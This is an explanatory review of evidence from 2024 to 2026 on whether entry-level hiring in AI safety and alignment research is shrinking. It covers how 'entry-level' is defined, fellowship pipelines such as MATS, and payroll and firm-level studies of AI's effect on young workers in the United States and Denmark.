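# Are entry-level jobs in AI and alignment research shrinking? The hiring evidence, 2024 to 2026

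## What an entry-level role is and how people enter AI safety work

AI safety research is technical work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Its best-known branch, alignment research, tries to make those systems do what their developers and users intend. People enter the field much as they enter other technical fields, by learning to program, finding someone experienced to work under, and applying for junior jobs. Since 2025, economists, employers and job seekers have argued over whether junior technical jobs are disappearing and whether AI is the reason.

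The best-known evidence concerns young American workers in general. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records to study employment among 22- to 25-year-olds. By June 2026, their employment in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in less exposed occupations. The paper describes this gap without claiming to prove that AI caused it. AI safety is too small a field to show up in such records, so the evidence there comes from job adverts, fellowship figures and people who hire.

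### What counts as entry-level

An entry-level role is a paid job open to someone with at most about two years of relevant work experience. The two-year limit is a convention, and sources differ. The World Bank's tiers, which the staffing company Adecco Group (2026) cites, put entry level at zero to two years. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, typically allows zero to one and classes a job that requires two as mid-level. University of Minnesota Duluth's *You’ve got your degree* (2026) allows zero to three and leaves out adverts that state no requirement.

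Economists who work with payroll records or household surveys mostly use age as a stand-in for experience, but their brackets differ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use 22 to 25, while a commonly quoted unemployment rate for college graduates covers ages 22 to 27. These brackets include a 24-year-old with six years of work experience and exclude a 30-year-old just out of a PhD who may have none. Whether the PhD itself counts as experience is a judgment call, and an important one in a research field. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), an employer survey, avoids the problem by asking companies about people who take up work in their field for the first time, for example after vocational training or a degree. That definition includes a 40-year-old who has retrained, whom an age bracket would miss.

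Job titles give yet another answer, and Indeed's figures show how much the choice of method matters. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) searched titles for keywords, counting "junior" and "associate" as junior and "senior", "lead" and "principal" as senior. By that method, 2% of software development adverts in August 2025 were junior, 30.7% were senior, and the remaining two thirds had no label. Indeed then switched to an algorithm that sorts adverts by the responsibilities and training involved. It classed 4.5% of software adverts in the first quarter of 2026 as entry-level and 69.3% as senior. Most of the rise in the senior share comes from the change of method, because the two counts are only half a year apart and Indeed estimates that the senior share in tech as a whole rose just nine percentage points between 2019 and 2025.

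AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counts a role as open to beginners if the title contains a marker such as "intern", "fellow", "junior" or "new-grad", or if the description states a minimum of two years' experience or less. This excludes adverts that meet neither condition, even if the employer would accept a beginner, and most adverts in the sample state no minimum. Including "fellow" also adds fixed-term placements to the count.

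Entry-level jobs can go to experienced people, who compete with newcomers for them. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that in May 2026, people with ten or more years of experience sent 30% of all applications to entry-level postings, more than any other experience group. That figure covers trucking and home care as well as software, and experienced people in tech tend to apply for more senior roles.

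### Four claims in one sentence

"Entry-level roles are shrinking" can mean any of these:

1. Employers offer fewer junior jobs than before.
2. Junior jobs make up a smaller share of all hiring.
3. Each applicant has worse odds of getting a junior job.
4. Employers demand more of the juniors they do hire.

People slide between them constantly, and they can come apart. Take an invented employer that grows quickly over a few years.

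| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All hires | 50 | 150 |
| Junior hires | 10 | 15 |
| Junior share of hires | 20% | 10% |
| Applicants for junior jobs | 200 | 1,500 |
| Hires per applicant | 5% | 1% |

The number of junior hires has risen by half, but their share of all hires has halved, and an applicant's odds of being hired are a fifth of what they were. A reporter could truthfully write either that this employer hires more beginners than before or that it is moving away from hiring them.

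The table doesn't show whether the fourth claim is true. The employer may have once hired people straight from a degree and now require a published paper, or it may have changed nothing. We can't tell which from the falling odds of being hired. If the 1,300 extra applicants never had a chance, good candidates are if anything better off, because they now compete for 15 places instead of ten. A higher bar can also look like a loss of jobs. If an employer changes an advert to require three years of experience instead of one, the job is no longer counted as entry-level, even though the work is the same.

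Real figures also show that the number of junior adverts can fall without a fall in their share of all adverts. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the number of Indeed adverts with junior titles fell by 7%, but the junior share fell in only about a third of sectors. Junior jobs were contracting along with the whole market. Under the newer method, entry-level postings fell by about 6% between January 2025 and May 2026 while senior postings rose by 13.5%, and the entry-level share slipped too.

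Central Washington University's *What 2025 taught us about the labor market* (2026) reports 23 applications per full-time job for the class of 2026, up from 11 for the class of 2023. If every student sends twice as many applications, this ratio doubles but each student's chance of finding a job stays roughly the same. The increase therefore overstates, by an unknown amount, how much harder it has become to find work.

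Stated experience requirements have also risen. Fortune (2026) reports, from Indeed data on tech adverts, that the share seeking at least five years of experience rose from 37% in mid-2022 to 42% in mid-2025, while the share open to people with two to four years fell from 46% to 40%. If both shares have the same base, adverts with a lower requirement or none went from 17% to 18%. The change mainly affected people with a few years of experience and hardly affected complete beginners, who already had few openings. Indeed's task-based series shows the same pattern. Between 2019 and 2025, the mid-level share of tech postings fell by 7.7 percentage points and the entry-level share by just over one.

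### Stocks, flows and exposure

In economics, a stock is everyone who has a job at a given date, and a flow is the people who start or leave jobs during a period. A company can stop hiring juniors and still employ many of them a year later. The stock of workers aged 22 to 25 falls by one whenever one of them turns 26, even if nobody leaves a job.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the number of young workers can shrink because employers hire fewer of them, don't replace those who leave, or end their jobs sooner. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the gap they found mainly to reduced hiring. Using public data, Meng and Chen found that the split between hiring and leaving depends on whether one counts people who start and quit within the same quarter. They also caution that a relative decline need not be an absolute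 one. In the household survey they used, the number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed, and the gap came from changes in the comparison groups.

AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work current AI systems could do or assist with. In the most widely used version, by Eloundou and colleagues, a task gets full weight if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and half weight if that would need extra software. Anthropic's version starts from the same judgments but counts only tasks for which people use its Claude models often enough at work. Neither score accounts for whether a particular employer has adopted AI, so a fall in hiring in "exposed" jobs may include firms that have never used it.

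### Who employs AI safety researchers

The employers fall into four groups. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have safety teams. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as the top three places to learn empirical research. Independent safety organisations include METR, which assesses whether advanced models could pose catastrophic risks, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are unsafe. Universities have research groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Governments have also begun to hire, most visibly through the UK's AI Security Institute.

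The AI safety field is small. For 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI, with a range of 76 to 536. Olson (2026) roughly counted safety staff at the labs in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives the total as about 373 out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with around 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. "Safety staff" has no clear definition, so the total is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. In a field this small, a hiring spree or freeze at one employer can change any percentage.

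80,000 Hours distinguishes research leads from research contributors within these organisations. Leads propose projects, set direction and manage a team. They need theoretical understanding and research taste, which is skill at choosing worthwhile questions and experiments, and the vast majority have a PhD. Contributors carry out the research. In empirical work, which involves running experiments on existing models, many contributors are software engineers, and they need to be very good ones. Theoretical work, which is closer to mathematics, has fewer jobs of either kind. At some large labs, the boundary between lead and contributor has blurred.

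Years of experience may be the wrong measure for contributors, because a talented student with no employment history could pass either of two rough tests that many people with five years in an ordinary software job would fail. The guide quotes one from Google DeepMind's safety researchers, who say that someone who can reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours is probably worth interviewing for a research engineer role. A hiring manager at Anthropic suggested a similar test, which is whether someone could write a complex new feature or fix a very serious bug in a major machine-learning library within a few weeks.

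Being new to AI safety is also different from being junior. The field is so young that few people have five or more years of experience in it. Employers told BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, that they look instead for a strong record on similar projects elsewhere. An engineer who joins after a decade at a software company is new to the field, but her job is probably not entry-level.

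### From course to fellowship to job

Strong software engineers can apply for some contributor jobs directly, and aspiring research leads often do a doctorate first, which takes four to six years. Most other people start by learning programming and basic machine learning, then take a course on alignment or a more hands-on one such as ARENA, which teaches research engineering. They then do a fellowship, which is a funded, fixed-term research placement with a mentor. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an overview of what organisations and training programmes have published about hiring, Zurek (2026) describes fellowships as apparently the default way for researchers to enter the field.

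MATS is a nonprofit fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks working full-time on a research project under a mentor from a lab, safety organisation or other research group, and can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. The summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The programme moved to three cohorts a year in 2026 (MATS, 2026).

The Anthropic Fellows Program is a four-month placement in which Anthropic researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one, develop it with a mentor and aim to publish the result. Fellows don't need a PhD, a machine-learning background or earlier papers. According to Anthropic's job advert, the program paid fellows in the United States $3,850 a week in its mid-2026 cohorts. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025.

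The number of fellows is a rough measure of how many beginners are entering AI safety, because some fellows are experienced and some work in other areas. Anthropic recruits fellows "regardless of previous experience", and MATS (2026) encourages applications from policy professionals with backgrounds in fields such as national security. USC Viterbi, an engineering school that advertises the Anthropic program to its graduating students, lists tracks in machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning for the January 2027 cohort, alongside those in AI safety and security.

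Fellowships are also temporary, so fellows need another position afterward. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026, several times 80,000 Hours' estimate of the size of the whole technical field in 2022. The field has grown since, and some fellows can return to a degree, but permanent jobs seem unlikely to appear at that rate. Both Zurek and 80,000 Hours point to a shortage of people who can manage and mentor newcomers, which would limit junior hiring even if AI had no effect on it.

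## Payroll records of young workers in AI-exposed jobs

ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, runs the payroll of firms with more than 26 million workers. Since August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues have used a sample of its records to ask whether young people are losing ground in the occupations where AI can do the most. The latest version of their paper, from August 2026, follows workers through June 2026 and reports six facts:

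1. There is no sign of mass job loss. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
2. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations show the 19% employment gap. Older workers show no comparable gap.
3. The gap has widened, from 15% in July 2025.
4. It comes mainly from fewer hires, with no rise in departures.
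5. Employment of young workers has fallen where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. It is flat or rising where they mostly use AI as an aid.
6. Base pay has changed much less than employment.

### The sample and the exposure scores

The main sample includes only full-time workers under 70 at firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves 3.5 to 5 million people a month. Using the same firms throughout prevents changes in ADP's client list from looking like changes in hiring, but it also excludes every company that opened or closed during the period. Firms that survive tend to grow, and employment in the sample rose by 6.3% while US nonfarm payroll employment rose by 3.1%. The sample also overrepresents large firms and manufacturers and has very few firms with under ten employees. The pattern among young workers stayed much the same when firms were allowed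 to enter and leave the sample.

The main advantage of payroll data is sample size. The first version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper used a sample of 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 each month. The Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, includes only 23 to 48 software developers of that age.

ADP sorts more than 7,000 job titles into standard occupations. These are then ranked by their exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues and divided into fifths. Software developers, accountants, receptionists and customer service representatives are in the most exposed fifth, while plumbers, cleaners and construction labourers are in the least exposed. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) includes mathematicians among the most exposed occupations. The fifths contain similar numbers of occupations but very different numbers of people. In the sample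 behind Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the main results every month, the most exposed fifth had 38.3% of all workers in November 2022 and the least exposed had 6.4%.

About 30% of workers in the payroll sample have no job title on file. Where possible, Brynjolfsson and colleagues filled the gap with the same person's occupation at another date. With this method, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations was 12% below its November 2022 level by June 2026. It was 8% below when missing titles were left blank and 7% below when they were filled only from earlier records. The paper concludes that this choice doesn't drive its findings, which seems more accurate for the direction of the change than for its size.

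### What a 19% gap means

The gap compares young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI with young workers in other occupations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, they would have employed 110 young workers in June 2026 for every 100 in November 2022. They employed about 89, or 19% fewer.

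It is hard to tell from the gap alone how many jobs were lost. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each start with 100 young workers. If exposed employment falls to 90 while less exposed employment rises to 111, the gap is 1 − 90/111, or about 19%, even though exposed employment fell by only 10%. Other combinations of changes in the two groups would produce the same gap.

| Exposed employment, from 100 | Less exposed employment, from 100 | Gap | Exposed jobs lost |
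|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 100 | 19% | 19 |
| 90 | 111 | 19% | 10 |
| 100 | 123 | 19% | 0 |

The real figures are close to the middle row. The claim that AI has eliminated 19% of young people's jobs in exposed occupations would be true only in the top row.

People who switch between the two groups also count twice in the gap. If a graduate can't find work as an accountant and becomes a nursing assistant, she lowers exposed employment and raises less exposed employment, so the gap widens even though she has a job. Something like this may be happening on a large scale. In November 2022, the two most exposed fifths employed about 57% of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample, so an 11% fall there lowered the age group's total employment by about 6%. Growth elsewhere offset most of that, and the total fell by only 1.9%. The gap can therefore be large while unemployment stays steady, and *The Early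 Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in summer 2026.

Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%. If demand for accounting or programming had collapsed, 40-year-old accountants and programmers should have suffered too. In a regression across some 600 occupations, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth. The gap was about five points for those aged 26 to 30, which is within the margin of error, and close to zero for people over 35.

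A weakness of this comparison is that a freeze on all hiring, whatever its cause, would shrink the youngest group first. Almost everyone in a job at 23 was hired recently, while employers can keep their 40-year-old workers without hiring anyone.

### Fewer hires, steady departures and pay

Each new pairing of a worker and a firm counts as a hire, and each pairing that ends counts as a separation. The hiring and separation rates are the year's totals divided by the group's headcount a year earlier. Since 2022 both rates have fallen for every age group, which economists call a "low-hire, low-fire" market. Among young workers, hiring rates diverged between the most and least exposed fifths, while separations fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth as in the least exposed.

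So 24-year-olds in exposed jobs seem no more likely to leave them than before, while those looking for such jobs face fewer openings. But the count combines layoffs and resignations, so a larger fall in resignations could mask an increase in layoffs. Fewer departures also leave employers with fewer vacancies to fill, so some of the fall in hiring may just reflect people staying in their jobs.

*‘It’s not going away’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo has argued that the general hiring slowdown explains the weak entry-level job market. The slowdown could hit exposed jobs harder because more of them require a degree, so more of their workers first enter the labour market at 22 or later. The authors reply that they see a similar divergence among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations that don't need a degree, where this timing differs less. That is a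 good answer to the claim that the slowdown explains everything, though the slowdown surely explains part of the weak hiring in both more and less exposed jobs.

The junior share of hiring has moved in the same direction as the number of junior jobs. With age as the measure of seniority, the estimated drop in this share from 2019 to 2025 was about one percentage point larger for each additional standard deviation of AI exposure. Using 2019 as the baseline makes this difference look somewhat larger, because the same measure was 0.43 points lower in 2018 and 0.48 points lower in 2022 than in 2019.

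The pay figures are much less informative. Average base salaries, adjusted for inflation, changed similarly across age groups and levels of AI exposure. These averages could mislead because a firm that stops hiring beginners is left with better-paid workers, so the paper also examines new hires and workers who stayed at the same firm separately. Pay for those who stayed grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages, and starting pay for young hires had no obvious relationship with exposure. Wages often take time to adjust, and the records leave out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which can make up a large part of pay in technology. Employers could therefore have cut total pay without these figures showing it.

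### Where people use AI to automate

An exposure score measures what AI could do, so the paper uses Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to get closer to what people do with it. Anthropic has Claude sort these conversations into automation, where the user hands over a task, and what the paper now calls complementary use, where the user learns something, checks work or refines a draft with Claude's help. The line between the two is debatable. Pasting an error message back to Claude and asking for a fix counts as automation, so much everyday programming does too.

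Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. The gap was about four points for those aged 26 to 30 and shrank further with age. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but was associated with slightly higher growth for workers over 40. More recent usage data gave similar results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this age pattern their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting jobs. Interest rates or remote work could more easily explain a simple fall in office employment than this pattern. But the analysis compares occupations, rather than comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't.

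The paper's explanation is that AI replaces codified knowledge, the sort people learn from textbooks, while experienced staff rely more on tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. To test this, the researchers had a language model rate thousands of job descriptions for both kinds of knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations heavy in codified knowledge, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant after controlling for the share of workers with a degree. The explanation is plausible, but the test hardly distinguishes it from a general problem in graduate jobs.

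### Young software developers

In the first version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 in the sample had fallen by nearly 20% from its late 2022 peak by July 2025. This figure is similar to the 19% gap only by coincidence, because it measures an actual fall in headcount, with no comparison group.

The 2026 revision charts the same group but gives no new figure. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's July 2026 dashboard update described large declines among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups, and growth among older developers. After ChatGPT's release, young developers' base pay rose somewhat faster than older developers', though the difference later narrowed. The faster rise may have occurred because employers cut back mainly on lower-paid junior engineers, which raises the average for those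 who remain.

Software employment had weakened before AI tools could do much programming. According to ADP Research, the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) attribute the decline to "various factors", not to AI alone, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*.

### How the estimate went from 13% to 19%

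The successive headline figures look like a steady climb, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Version | Data through | Comparison among 22- to 25-year-olds | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | Most against least exposed fifth, with firm controls | 13% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | Most against least exposed fifth, with firm controls | 16% |
| August 2026, looking back | July 2025 | Two most exposed fifths against other three, no controls | 15% |
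| August 2026 | June 2026 | Two most exposed fifths against other three, no controls | 19% |

The 19% is therefore comparable only with the 15%, which means the gap grew by about four percentage points in eleven months. The researchers say they now prefer the simple comparison because it requires no modelling choices.

Firm controls deal with a specific problem. If young workers in exposed jobs happen to work for companies that are in trouble, their employment will fall even if nobody at those companies has touched AI. To remove this effect, the authors fit the following model separately for each age group:

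log(expected employment in firm *f*, exposure group *q*, month *t*) = α(*f*, *q*) + β(*f*, *t*) + γ(*q*, *t*)

Here α captures the usual size of each exposure group within the firm, and β captures anything that raises or lowers employment across the whole firm in a given month, such as a bad quarter or a hiring freeze. γ measures whether firms changed employment in exposed occupations more than in the least exposed ones. A firm that cuts young accountants and young cleaners by the same percentage adds nothing to γ.

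With these controls, the results changed a lot between versions. The 13% fall reported in August 2025 corresponded to 11.7 log points, a unit close to a percentage for small changes. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same sample rules to their 2026 data, the fall in the most exposed fifth was 5.3 log points, too small to distinguish from zero. In the second most exposed fifth, it was 12.8 points, slightly more than before and statistically significant. With looser rules that let in more small firms, the falls were 6.8 and 11.3 points, both significant.

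*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses an improved method of matching job titles to exposure scores and starts filling in missing occupations. It acknowledges that the firm-level estimates are the most sensitive to these changes, and its summary of the revision says that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. This sensitivity should also make readers wary of the claim that the effect has grown from 13% to 19%. The raw gap has widened, but the part that remains after firm controls in the most exposed fifth now looks smaller than it did in 2025. The fall is larger in the second most exposed fifth, which includes many managers, lawyers and financial analysts, and this is odd if more exposure simply leads to fewer young workers.

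### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Lichtenberg reports that Google economists have blamed them for the fall in junior employment. If they are right, occupations sensitive to interest rates should account for most of the fall. The Stanford researchers tested this with existing estimates of how employment in each occupation responds to rate changes, and found that the more exposed an occupation is to AI, the less sensitive it tends to be to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and has little AI exposure. Controlling for this sensitivity changed the regression estimate from 17.9 percentage points to 17.8. The gap has also kept growing long after rates peaked.

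This reply is enough to reject interest rates as the main explanation for the whole pattern, but it is less convincing for technology companies. The sensitivity estimates cover workers of all ages and come from rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that make goods. They might miss software start-ups that stopped hiring graduates because they could no longer raise money.

A correction after heavy pandemic hiring seems to explain only part of the later fall in exposed occupations in general. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards, whereas a correction should stop somewhere near the old level. The authors also re-ran the regression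 without computer occupations, which left the estimate almost unchanged at 19.0 points instead of 19.3 (in the sample of firms that starts in 2021), and without technology firms, which reduced it to 16.6.

Those exclusions show that young workers in other exposed occupations have lost ground too, but they don't show why companies hire fewer programmers. They also leave the tax objection partly unanswered. From 2022, a change to Section 174 of the US tax code stopped companies from deducting research spending, including software development, in the year they spent the money, which may have discouraged them from hiring developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond in a footnote that the pattern holds without technology firms and computer occupations. A tax rule on research spending can't explain a fall among receptionists, but it may still have caused some of the fall among young developers,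 as may over-hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have conceded the most on timing. In the raw data, the lines for exposed and less exposed young workers start to separate around the end of 2022, when ChatGPT was new and few employers could have reorganised work around it. Frank and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before then. In their February 2026 note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that with firm controls the decline became notable only in 2024, and accepted that other causes at least partly explained the earlier falls. A start in 2024 fits the spread of useful AI tools much better. But this answer depends on the firm-controlled estimate for the most exposed fifth, which shrank when they later revised the data, so the answer is reasonable but looks weaker now than it did in February.

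The exposure scores might rank occupations badly, since they rest largely on a language model's judgment of which tasks a language model could speed up. The researchers have good evidence against this from five other measures, some older than ChatGPT and one built from conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. On each measure, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10% to 13%. The falls were also sharpest in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce. But those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies, and ADP's records don't identify firms, so the researchers couldn't check which employers had adopted AI.

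The more serious doubt is whether the scores pick up something other than AI. Exposed jobs are mostly desk jobs, and many require a degree. Graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. When the authors controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point difference halved to nine, which is only weakly significant. In the sample of firms that starts in 2021, it fell from 19 points to six, which could be due to chance. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be best at what people learn in degrees, in which case controlling for degrees removes part of AI's own effect. The authors present the two estimates as a range without choosing between them, and the payroll data can't show which explanation is right.

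Remote work is a weaker alternative explanation in these records, since controlling for it leaves a difference of about 15 points. But Lambert and Schindler, using data from online professional profiles and job adverts, found that remote work explained the fall in the junior share of hiring and AI exposure did not. The Stanford researchers followed their method closely and attribute the disagreement to the different data.

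ADP's clients may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was lower in the most exposed fifth of jobs than in the least exposed fifth by 2.2 percentage points in the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, and by 13.2 points in the payroll sample. The survey's gap is within its margin of error. The two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, at 21.3 and 23.1 points. They differ most for education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young employment growing faster in exposed jobs. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the 2024 survey explains some of the discrepancy. The 19% figure is probably too high for the economy as a whole, but the evidence of a fall in young employment is considerably stronger for white-collar industries, which include most technology jobs.

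### Research jobs and small employers

Very little of this applies directly to AI safety, partly because the field is small. A research group that opened in 2022 also can't be in the main sample, because it has no payroll records for 2021, and groups with fewer than ten staff hardly appear. The firms are anonymous, so nobody using the data could identify Anthropic or METR even if they were ADP clients.

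The study's job and age categories don't fit alignment research well either. There is no standard occupation for alignment researchers, so most of them would probably be grouped in payroll data with software developers or computer scientists, whose work and employers are mostly quite different. The age bracket leaves out most people who start after a doctorate. Payroll records also include only people who got a job, so the study provides evidence on the number of junior jobs and their share of hiring, but not on how many people applied for each job or what employers required.

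A high exposure score for programming or mathematics doesn't show whether hiring will rise or fall. As the paper points out, higher productivity can raise or lower employment, depending partly on how much demand grows as output gets cheaper. If AI lets one engineer run twice as many safety experiments, a team with money and many open questions might hire more juniors, while a team short of supervisors might hire fewer.

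The paper's closest comparison with research work is its separate analysis of occupations in which more than 70% of workers have a degree. Employment in these occupations fell overall, but the difference between the more and less exposed ones was much smaller than in the full sample. Graduates seeking technical research jobs have reason to expect a harder market than in 2022, but these records are only weak evidence that the cause is AI exposure rather than a wider problem with graduate hiring.

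## Other studies of AI and junior hiring, in the United States and abroad

ADP's records show which occupations young people have lost ground in, but not which employers use AI. If AI is the cause, junior jobs should shrink most at the firms that have adopted it. Two pairs of economists have tested this, one in the United States and one in Denmark, with opposite results. Researchers in France, Sweden and Canada have studied whether young people are also losing ground in jobs exposed to AI outside the United States. In most places they are, but the link to employers' actual use of AI is much less certain.

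### American firms that recruit AI integrators

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses LinkedIn profiles and job adverts from the data company Revelio Labs. "Seniority-biased" means that a technology reduces demand for junior staff more than for senior staff. The latest version, from May 2026, covers about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms between 2015 and 2025.

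The study counts a firm as an AI adopter if it posted at least one advert for an "integrator", someone who would build generative AI into the firm's work. A keyword search followed by a language model identified these adverts. By March 2025 there were 10,433 adopters, which made up under 4% of the firms but about 16% of the jobs because adopters tend to be large. Juniors are people in the bottom two of Revelio's seven seniority levels, which an algorithm assigns from job title, work history and age.

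Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters than at other firms, as it had since 2015. Like Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Hosseini and Lichtinger attribute the fall in junior employment mainly to reduced hiring. Juniors at adopters also became less likely to leave, but this drop was considerably smaller than the drop in hiring. Junior employment fell most among graduates of mid-ranking universities and less among graduates of the most and least prestigious ones.

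The 9% applies only to adopters. If adopters employ the same share of the sample's juniors as of its total staff, it comes to about 1.4% of all junior jobs in the sample. The true figure could be higher, since a firm can use AI without advertising for an integrator. It could be lower, because some of the juniors whom adopters didn't hire may have found work at the other firms. That would widen the difference between the two groups without reducing the total number of junior jobs.

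### How AI can help juniors and still reduce demand for them

Most experiments find that AI speeds up beginners more than experts at a given task, so one might expect employers to want more beginners. Hosseini and Lichtinger built a model to explain why they might want fewer. It ranks a firm's tasks by complexity, with juniors doing the simpler ones and seniors the rest, and splits the effect of AI into three parts:

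change in junior labour = displacement + productivity + reallocation

Displacement is the loss of the simplest tasks, which AI takes over completely, so it is always negative. Reallocation is zero or positive, because juniors who have AI help can take on some tasks that seniors used to do. The productivity part concerns the tasks that juniors keep. For each of these, the labour needed after adoption, as a fraction of the labour needed before, is

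ρ × (1 + δ)^(σ − 1)

Here δ is the juniors' productivity gain, and σ measures how easily the firm can substitute one task for another. The factor ρ is at most 1 and reflects the fall in the firm's overall costs. When σ is below 1, the firm needs a fairly fixed mix of tasks, and higher productivity means it needs fewer people. If σ is 0.5 and juniors become 25% more productive, each remaining task needs about 11% less junior labour, before any further reduction from ρ.

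The model holds the firm's output constant, so it leaves out any extra demand that cheaper work might bring.

Hosseini and Lichtinger then looked for these effects in job adverts. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' junior adverts, with no similar change in their senior ones. This is direct evidence of displacement. Tasks typical of senior staff didn't measurably move into junior adverts, so there is little sign of the reallocation that might make up for the displacement.

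### Doubts about the American result

As in the payroll data, the decline seems early for AI to have caused it. Junior employment at adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, only months after ChatGPT came out. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms hired fewer juniors because they expected to automate the work soon. They can't test this directly, and they note that the fall may prove temporary if firms expected too much. The timing is less of a problem in a second analysis, which aligns firms by the date of their first integrator advert. There was no significant difference in junior employment in the two years before the advert, and an 8% fall by two years after.

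Firms that adopted AI early may also differ from the rest in ways that affect juniors. For example, a large company that hired too many graduates in 2021 might cut back on juniors and also try AI early, without one causing the other. The researchers compared juniors with seniors in the same firm, which excludes causes that affect all its staff equally, and they controlled for industry-wide changes in the balance between juniors and seniors. They also found no sign that juniors at adopting firms respond differently to interest-rate shocks. These checks help, but they don't rule out that some adopters cut back only on juniors for reasons unrelated to AI.

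Another study that identifies AI firms from job adverts seems to find the opposite, but its evidence is much weaker. *Companies Building AI Are Hiring More Junior Office Workers, Not Fewer* (2026), a report by the data vendor Coresignal, finds that AI-exposed office work makes up 13.3% of entry-level adverts from firms that recruit AI builders, compared with 7.8% at similar firms. These shares don't show whether the firms recruiting AI builders advertise more entry-level jobs or fewer.

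### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Statistics Denmark to survey workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and teachers, about AI at their workplaces. In the late 2024 round, 25,000 of the 115,000 people invited responded, from 7,000 workplaces. The researchers linked their answers to official monthly records of jobs, hours and earnings up to December 2024.

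As in the United States, early-career employment had declined in exposed occupations. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots didn't account for the decline. They didn't differ from other workplaces in total employment or in whom they hired and lost, including among early-career workers. This was true even where the employer also provided its own chatbot and training. Average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the study rules out any larger than 2%. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports that these results also hold for early-career jobs.

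The Danish evidence therefore shows that a gap in youth employment between occupations can exist without any visible connection to employers' AI policies. This seriously weakens the case for reading the American payroll gap as a direct measure of AI's effect.

However, the comparison would miss some real effects because workers in both groups use AI. At workplaces that neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, about 40% of workers had used one for work and roughly 7% did so daily. If experienced staff at both kinds of workplace now give a chatbot the work they used to give a junior, both will hire fewer juniors and the comparison will not detect the decline. The records also end before AI agents that can finish long programming tasks came into wide use.

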